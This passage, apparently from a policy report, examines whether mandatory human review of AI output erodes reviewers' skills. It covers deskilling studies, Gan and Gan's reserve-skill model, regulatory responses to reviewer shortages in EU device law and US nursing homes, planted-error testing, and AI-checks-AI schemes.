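A later Norwegian trial fits that explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

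| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI.

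The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. The experienced doctors gained nothing from AI, so they may never have come to depend on it.

A Japanese study followed 53 endoscopists for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from AI.

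Together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill among experts look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. But the doctors in all of them still guided the camera and searched for growths themselves. The studies don't show what happens to someone who only approves an AI's findings, or to a trainee who has never worked without AI.

### Learning by doing and learning by checking

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how people learn a new skill with AI by giving 52 programmers two tasks that used an unfamiliar Python library, a set of ready-made code. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on understanding concepts, reading code and finding errors, which are skills people need to check AI-written code. The AI group scored 17% lower and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

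Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%, compared with 39% for those who simply delegated. Those who repeatedly relied on it for debugging averaged 24%, the lowest score. About 26 people were spread across six such patterns, so each average reflects only a few people, and the better programmers may have chosen the better methods. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members had to fix their own errors.

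Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews experiments with mixed results on whether AI helps or harms learning. In a trial with about 1,000 high school students, an ordinary chatbot raised maths scores by 48% during practice but lowered them by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable harm. In a separate trial with 211 participants, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test, mainly among people who asked it to explain concepts. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support any claim about whole populations.

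Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that people can learn from finished AI output, in *Coach not crutch*. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, then had some practise on a cover letter with an AI tool that rewrote text according to those principles. The AI group put in less effort than people who practised alone, but afterwards wrote better letters without AI. The advantage was just as large a day later. In another experiment, people who only read an AI-revised letter improved as much as those who practised with the tool.

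Lira and colleagues' findings challenge the view that people learn only by struggling. A trainee lawyer who reads good AI drafts may learn what a good draft looks like faster than one who writes poor drafts alone. But the study tested whether people who had seen good examples could follow the same principles. A reviewer has to notice when a convincing draft is wrong, and reading correct ones may not teach that.

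None of these experiments has some novices do a task and others check finished AI output for errors, then tests both groups months later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) finds that no existing study can substitute for a delayed test of checking skill. Employers and lawmakers therefore don't know whether people who spend their careers checking AI output can become good at it.

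*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives a plausible account of when mandatory review might preserve training. It counts working out an answer as a check, even if the answer is wrong, but not copying a correct answer from the assistant. The theory also assumes that people then receive a correct explanation from an independent source. An insurance doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds neither works out the answers nor receives an explanation. Even a careful reviewer who approves a wrong output seldom learns that it was wrong.

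Teachers can design checking work that supplies both errors and feedback. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a programming class in which an AI assistant sometimes gave students code with small, realistic errors, along with feedback to help them find and fix the errors. The study covers 2,636 student sessions and examines how students responded and what they felt they had learned, so it doesn't establish that they became better reviewers than students who wrote code themselves. An employer could use the same method on real work by mixing known errors into a junior's queue and discussing the ones the junior missed.

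Without such tests, an employer may not notice that trainees have stopped learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that people who use AI to learn and people who use it to avoid learning both produce polished work while they have the tool. The difference appears only when they have to work without it, which may be years later.

### Translators and junior lawyers

Translators have dealt with this problem for longer than most professions. ISO 17100, an international standard that customers can write into contracts, requires a second qualified person to compare each translation with the original. In principle, that supports demand for people who can translate. But the standard excludes post-editing, in which a person corrects machine translation. ISO 18587 covers that work, and its 2017 version accepts experience in either translation or post-editing. Someone could therefore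 qualify as a post-editor through years of correcting machine translations, without having translated much from scratch.

Both standards are voluntary, so customers who wanted cheaper work could order under the less strict one or under neither. Much of a translator's work is now correcting machine output, often for less money per word. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used machine translation more. They estimate that the technology prevented more than 28,000 new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. The requirement for a qualified second reader didn't save those jobs because it never applied to most of the work that machines took over.

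Lawyers have a stronger legal position because someone accountable must sign each court filing. That requirement protects jobs for lawyers who can sign more than it protects training places. England requires would-be solicitors to complete two years of qualifying work experience, so someone has to employ them before they qualify, but no firm has to offer a place. Most American states license lawyers after law school and an exam, without requiring a similar period of work.

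What juniors learn from verifying AI drafts depends on the kind of check. They exercise judgement when they read the cited cases to decide whether they support the brief, but learn almost nothing from running a tool to confirm that the cases exist. Neither check teaches them to spot a missing argument as well as building the whole case would.

Hiring figures up to early 2025 show no collapse in junior legal work. A record 93.4% of 2024 US law graduates had jobs about ten months after graduating, according to NALP, which tracks legal careers. Law firms have since gained much better AI tools, and the employment rate doesn't show whether those graduates mostly draft documents themselves or approve AI drafts.

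Evidence on entry-level hiring in general is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but with no discernible fall in total headcount. According to Head Topics (November 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. These findings don't separate jobs with a review mandate from jobs without one, so they can't show whether mandates protect beginners. Margondai and colleagues say the expected shift of human work towards checking is barely visible in labour-market data so far.

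### A model of skill held in reserve

Gan and Gan model an organisation that checks work with both people and an automated tool, and must decide how much to spend on keeping its people skilled. The tool sometimes fails, and staff then have to find errors alone. In the model, the chance of detecting an error depends on the sum of three kinds of evidence:

chance of detection = Φ(√(baseline + human skill + tool) − 1.645)

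The baseline is what people without specialist training can see. Φ converts a score into a probability on a bell curve, and 1.645 corresponds to wrongly rejecting 5% of good work. The organisation's skill declines without practice or training. Both cost money, and new training takes time to work.

Gan and Gan then simulate organisations with three different tools. Each organisation chooses the level of practice that minimises its total cost, including all the harm from missed errors.

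| Tool | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while the tool works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong tool lets skill go because, while the tool works, extra skill improves detection too little to cover its cost. Under the formula, starting from the skill level that the medium organisation keeps, one more unit of skill raises detection by about 11 percentage points with no tool, 2 points with the medium tool and 0.1 points with the strong one.

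These simulated outcomes depend on the assumption that staff notice when the tool fails, which they might not. The model also treats human skill and the tool as largely interchangeable sources of evidence, but in a field where better tools make experts more useful, an organisation might keep more skill. The model doesn't include automation bias, which would make people less effective while the tool works.

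The strong tool is still the better choice on average. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one using the weak tool. But during failures alone, the organisation with the strong tool misses more errors, 41.3% compared with 23.0%. Keeping a reserve of skill therefore makes most sense where an error during a failure would be disastrous, or where someone might deliberately exploit the failure.

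A promise to retrain people after the tool fails isn't enough. Suppose an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and must make four decisions, one per period, before new training takes effect. It has to start with at least 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37, to still have a level of 1 at the fourth decision. Trainees who are due to qualify in the meantime lower the starting level it needs, which would give an employer under such a requirement a reason to keep a training programme running.

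The model also supports the pessimists' point about who bears the harm from errors. With the medium tool, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it. When the tool fails, it detects 23% of errors, compared with 50% for the fully responsible organisation. An employer is in much the same position when missed errors mostly hurt patients or borrowers and fines are small.

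Gan and Gan recommend borrowing three features of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of checking without the tool, regular tests on cases with known answers, and supervised practice for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch rather than hours worked. In the simulation, guaranteeing staff could always catch at least half the errors without the tool would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the strong tool and would not raise them for the others.

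Measuring skill this way takes many cases. A test with 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones gives a usable estimate of someone's ability but can't reliably detect a small decline. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need few or no skilled people in reserve if it can safely delay its decisions or use a second, independent tool.

### Whether oversight erodes its own basis

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because reviewers stay competent through practice and AI now does the work that gave them that practice. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts gradually becomes worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

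In Gan and Gan's model, better tools can lead organisations to keep less skill, which supports part of this claim. The article also says that oversight depreciates "task by task" from the first day, but the evidence doesn't support this. The Norwegian and Japanese doctors showed no clear decline, and the Polish doctors may have become less attentive or seen different patients rather than lost skill. The article gives no evidence for its assertion that in many cases today's overseers couldn't do the work without AI.

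The article also cites AI's rising test scores as evidence that the problem is urgent. On doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65%, while leading models went from 39% to roughly 94% in under three years. This improvement in the models doesn't show that experts are losing skill. A reviewer can keep all her skill and still be unable to judge a system that outperforms her, and more practice won't solve that.

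When people lose the skill, they lose it because a machine now does the work, and this would happen even if no law required them to review the result. A legal duty to review can slow the loss if it requires practice without the machine, but not if it requires only a signature.

The article recommends that reviewers regularly work without the system, as pilots do, and demonstrate that they can override it. Gan and Gan propose something similar. This would help people who already know the job, but someone who starts work in 2027 has no earlier skill to maintain. Their employer would have to give them real cases to work through alone, and pay for the slower work and the supervision.

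## What lawmakers do when there are too few reviewers

If employers don't train enough reviewers, lawmakers eventually have to decide what to do about a rule that too few people can carry out. Two recent laws outside AI had this problem. A European law on medical devices required certificates from expert bodies that couldn't issue them fast enough, and an American rule on nursing homes required more staff than most homes had.

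### Too few bodies to certify medical devices

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) gave manufacturers until 26 May 2024 to replace certificates issued under the older device laws. Only notified bodies could issue the new ones, and figures in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) showed that they were working too slowly to finish in time. They had issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022, while 21,376 old ones were due to expire between January 2023 and the deadline. If their pace didn't change, they expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline.

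New bodies couldn't fill the gap quickly. Another 26 organisations had applied to become notified bodies, but approval took an average of 842 days. The shortage of assessors was only part of the problem, because many manufacturers weren't ready either.

Devices without a valid certificate would have had to leave the market, which might have left hospitals short of them. Parliament and the Council therefore passed Regulation 2023/607, which moved the deadline to December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December 2028 for the rest. Manufacturers got the extra time only if they had already taken steps towards the new certificate. Officials also made it easier for notified bodies to hire qualified staff, accepted partly remote audits, postponed the bodies' own reassessments and funded grants to build capacity.

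The table compares the Commission's figures with the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 20th NB survey (MDR/IVDR)* (2026).

| | Late 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notified bodies for medical devices | 36 | 52 |
| Applications received so far | 8,120 | 32,898 |
| Certificates issued so far | 1,990 | 18,010 |

The difference between the number of applications and the number of certificates doesn't show how many applications are waiting, because one application can lead to several certificates and some applications only ask for changes to an existing one. By the end of June 2024, a month after the original deadline, notified bodies had issued 8,900 certificates, more than they had forecast. Even so, the original deadline would have forced many devices off the market.

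The shortage has since eased. At the end of 2025, 48 of the 52 notified bodies were accepting new clients, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 19th NB survey (MDR/IVDR)* (2026). The same number reported that manufacturers were asking to submit their technical documents late, and 22 said fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had finished switching. A later deadline gives assessors time to recruit but also gives manufacturers a reason to wait. The bodies' assessment staff, equivalent to 4,897 full-time employees, grew by only 0.2% in six months, so a rush in 2027 could overwhelm them again.

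In January 2022, lawmakers also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests, which have their own law. By October 2023, manufacturers had applied for only 1,378 assessments and received 677 certificates, according to EU Monitor. Lawmakers extended the deadlines again in 2024.

The Commission's 2025 proposal to revise device law would reduce the need for assessors. It would move some devices, including some software, to a lower risk class that doesn't require a notified body, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025). The UK government notes that most certificates would no longer expire after five years, although notified bodies would still carry out periodic risk-based reviews. The Commission expects the whole package to save €3.3 billion a year, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden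 of the rules on medical devices* (2025).

Reclassification could also reduce human oversight of medical AI. Software that no longer needed a notified body would no longer be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, so a hospital that used it wouldn't have to assign a competent overseer. This would happen even if lawmakers rejected the separate proposal to take devices out of the Act's main regime.

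### Too few nurses for American nursing homes

In May 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services set minimum staffing levels for nursing homes. The rule required a registered nurse on site at all times and at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 hours from nurse aides. A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours a day, or about 44 eight-hour shifts.

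Only 19% of nursing homes met all three minimums for staff hours in late 2023, according to KFF's *A Closer Look at the Final Nursing Facility Rule*. Nearly 60% met the minimum for total hours, so many had enough staff time but not the required mix of nurses and aides.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the nursing home industry roughly agreed on how many more staff homes needed, but disagreed about whether homes could find and pay them. Altarum's *Nursing Home Staffing Shortages and the New Federal Nursing Home Standards* reports that CMS estimated a shortage of 12,639 registered nurses and 76,376 aides under its draft rule. The industry's *Staffing Mandate Analysis*, from AHCA/NCAL, estimated that homes would need about 102,000 more full-time staff under the slightly stricter final rule, at a cost of $6.8 billion a year.

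Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reports that supporters of the staffing minimums wanted to improve care in homes whose thin staffing had drawn attention after the Covid-19 pandemic. A numerical minimum is also easy to check. KFF's figures partly support the supporters' case, because 41% of non-profit homes met the hourly minimums but only 11% of for-profit homes did. Both recruit from the same labour market, which suggests that some of the shortfall came from what owners chose to spend, though non-profit homes may also have had more money per resident.

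Opponents said that homes would close, especially in rural and tribal areas where nurses are hard to recruit. CMS came to agree after the change of government. In *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), it criticised the minimums as "one-size-fits-all" and cited a projected national shortage of 295,800 nurses. The original rule had given rural homes extra time, until May 2029, to meet the separate minimums for nurses and aides, according to ASPE, the health department's policy research office.

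The government also offered a small amount of money for recruitment. KFF's *What Share of Nursing Facilities Might Meet Proposed New Requirements* puts the incentives, such as scholarships and tuition payments, at over $75 million. That is about 1% of what the industry expected the rule to cost in one year.

Republican-led states and industry groups sued, and in 2025 two federal courts struck down the main staffing requirements. The Texas court held that CMS had exceeded its authority, so it might have struck down the rule even if there had been enough nurses. In July 2025 Congress barred CMS from enforcing the requirements until 30 September 2034, and in December CMS repealed them. Homes have returned to the older federal standard, which requires a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day. CMS never enforced the new minimums, so nobody knows how many homes would have hired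 enough staff and how many would have closed.

### Delay is the most common response

The EU has also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the late setup of national authorities. They did not cite a lack of competent overseers, which would have been hard to establish because the Act doesn't define competence.

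Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk requirements excessive and complains that the EU has only given itself more time. Employers could use that time to train overseers, but the amending law does little to help them beyond offering general support for AI literacy.

Under certain conditions, the EU lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess high-risk AI in those products without first obtaining a separate designation under the AI Act. This permission lasts 18 months, until January 2028. The duties for AI in products begin about six months after it ends, so the permission will mainly help manufacturers who seek an early assessment.

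Lawmakers who face a shortage of reviewers can delay the rule, exempt some cases, lower the standard, accept less thorough review, forbid the automated use or pay for more reviewers. The table shows what they did or proposed, and also covers the AI literacy duty.

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Delay the rule | Diagnostic tests (2022 and 2024), medical devices (2023), nursing homes (2025), AI Act (2026) |
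| Exempt some cases | Some medical software (proposed in 2025), later copies of AI systems already on sale |
| Lower the standard | Nursing home repeal (2025), AI literacy and temporary rights for existing notified bodies (2026) |
| Accept thinner review | Partly remote audits and less frequent reassessment of notified bodies (2022) |
| Forbid the automated use | None |
| Pay for supply | EU grants for notified bodies, US incentives for nursing home staff |

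Delay is the most common response and often the first. It needs no budget and leaves the principle intact, so lawmakers don't have to admit that they may never enforce the rule. Delay can be an evasion, but it can also give the number of reviewers time to grow. The EU delayed its medical device rules, and by 2026 it had 16 more notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices. They had issued nine times as many certificates. But officials had also helped them hire and grow, and the AI Act's new dates come with no similar programme for overseers.

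The table covers only a few laws, all of which ran into trouble. Other rules have lasted, such as the US limit of 100 cervical smear slides a day per screener, which has been in place since 1992 even though the number of screeners has fallen sharply. Less thorough review is probably more common than the table suggests, because employers can shorten each check without a legislature's approval. Cigna's doctors, for example, signed denials in bulk while the law still required medical judgement.

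Nobody in these cases was willing to let the strict rule stop the activity. The MDR would have removed uncertified devices from the market, and lawmakers changed it because patients needed those devices. Banning an AI system that nobody can properly review should be easier while people still do the work without it. A benefits office that has kept its caseworkers can switch the software off, but one that has replaced most of them would leave applicants waiting for months if it did. A ban would then be about as hard to enforce as the MDR's first deadline.

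### Checking the riskiest cases

An organisation with too few reviewers could check some cases properly rather than rush all of them. The hypothetical agency, for example, has 120,000 AI-drafted decisions a year, of which 2,400 are wrong. Its eight reviewers have 8,000 hours in total, enough to spend 4 minutes on every draft or 12 minutes on a third of them. Four-minute checks catch half of the wrong drafts they cover, and 12-minute checks catch 80%.

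| How reviewers use their time | Wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes on every draft | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 12 minutes on a random third | 640 | 1,760 |
| 12 minutes on the riskiest third, which contains 75% of the errors | 1,440 | 960 |
| 12 minutes on the riskiest third, which contains 50% of the errors | 960 | 1,440 |

Choosing by risk beats hurrying only if the selected third contains more than 62.5% of the errors. The agency can't know whether it does unless it also checks some of the drafts it considers safe. In the third scenario, if the agency used a tenth of its full checks on a random sample of those drafts, reviewers would find about 25 errors, and the agency could estimate how many hundred errors it was missing.

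The other 80,000 applicants would get no human check. Lawmakers would have to change any law that requires a person to approve every decision. A refused applicant may reasonably ask why they were denied a reviewer because of a statistical score. Applicants could also learn which answers make a file look safe.

American laboratories rescreening negative smears and radiologists in Sweden's MASAI trial already used risk to decide which cases got a second look. Using risk to decide who gets any human review at all is a bigger step, because in both those settings a person had already examined every slide or image, or at least the parts a machine had selected.

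### Proof before use and tests afterwards

Ben Green's survey found that people are largely unable to oversee algorithms as policies expect. He proposed "institutional oversight," under which a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and present evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the system.

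This would reveal a shortage early. If the invented agency had to test its reviewers at their real caseload, it would discover what a 4-minute check misses before any applicant was harmed. Refusing permission is also easier at that stage, because the agency still has staff who can do the work.

But someone has to judge the evidence. If assessors are scarce, as they have been under the device law, a demand for proof could delay useful systems for years or lead officials to accept a weak study to clear the queue. Results also go out of date when the software or the staff change. The FDA has adopted part of the idea by requiring reader tests for some mammography software. Clinics that buy the software don't have to repeat the tests with their own staff, though, and none of the AI review laws covered here requires Green's full procedure.

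An employer could check whether reviewers remain effective after approval by adding drafts that contain known errors to the ordinary queue and counting how many each reviewer catches. A reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each draft handles 5,000 a year, so 50 drafts with one planted error each would take 1% of their time. A strong reviewer would catch about 40 of the errors and a weak one about 25, a difference too large to be due to chance.

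Testing reviewers with planted errors is cheap for the information it provides, but the errors have to resemble those the AI really makes. If the employer plants obvious ones, everyone will pass. The employer must also ensure that a planted error never reaches a real applicant. A regulator that removes reviewers who fail will make the shortage worse at first, so the test needs to lead to training or smaller caseloads as well.

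Airport security services insert fake images of weapons among the X-ray images of bags that screeners check. Unlike people who take PERFORMS or the test for reading cervical smears, these screeners don't know when a test is coming. None of the AI review laws described here requires testing reviewers with hidden errors.

### Practice and paid training

A rule could require reviewers to do some of the work without AI, as Gan and Gan propose. This would help them notice when the system fails and take over from it. It would also leave less time for checking when reviewers are already scarce. If the agency's eight reviewers spent 5% of their hours deciding cases without AI, they would lose 400 hours of checking, enough time for 2,000 full checks.

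In medicine, turning the AI off so that reviewers can practise could harm patients. After the MASAI results, few women would volunteer to be screened without it. Reviewers can instead practise on old cases, or record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Reactor operators and pilots must do a minimum amount of practice, but none of the AI review rules described here requires a minimum amount of work without AI.

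Practice doesn't create new reviewers, so someone also has to pay for trainees. A training levy would collect money from every employer in a field and return it to those that train. In the earlier invented example, a levy grant of €40,000 per trainee would turn the firm's €35,000 loss on each one into a €5,000 gain. The rivals that hire away half the trainees would have paid part of the cost through the levy.

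Levies and funded posts are the most direct way to address a shortage, but they work slowly. A government that decided in 2027 to pay for more radiologists might wait until 2036 for the first of them. Employers may also claim money for training they would have provided anyway, or relabel a short AI course as preparation for review. Britain has charged large employers a levy for apprenticeships since 2017, and Medicare pays for hospital training in the United States. Neither scheme ties the number of training places to a legal duty to review AI.

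### Using AI to check AI

If AI increases the volume of work faster than anyone can train reviewers, a second AI system could check every output and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Suppose the agency's second system flags 90% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers would then receive 8,040 drafts instead of 120,000. At 12 minutes each, these would take about 1,600 hours, the work of fewer than two people. The reviewers would catch 1,728 of the 2,400 errors, compared with 1,200 if eight people hurried through every draft.

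The calculation depends on the second system flagging the first one's errors. Two models trained on similar data may make the same errors. If the second flagged only half of the wrong drafts, reviewers would catch 960 and miss 1,440, a worse result than if they had hurried. The agency's records might still look excellent, because the two systems would agree on nearly every case.

The people who settled the disagreements would also need more skill than ordinary reviewers, because they would see mostly hard cases, perhaps with a persuasive explanation from each system. They would have little routine work to learn from.

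Lawmakers have adopted one part of this arrangement, reserving human review for disputes, in the UK's rules on automated decisions and the Digital Services Act's rules on complaints. Using one system to check another is so far mostly voluntary, as with tools that compare a lawyer's citations with a database. None of the review duties described here lets a second AI system replace the required human reviewer. Before allowing this, a legislature could ask for full human checks on a random sample of the cases in which both systems agreed.
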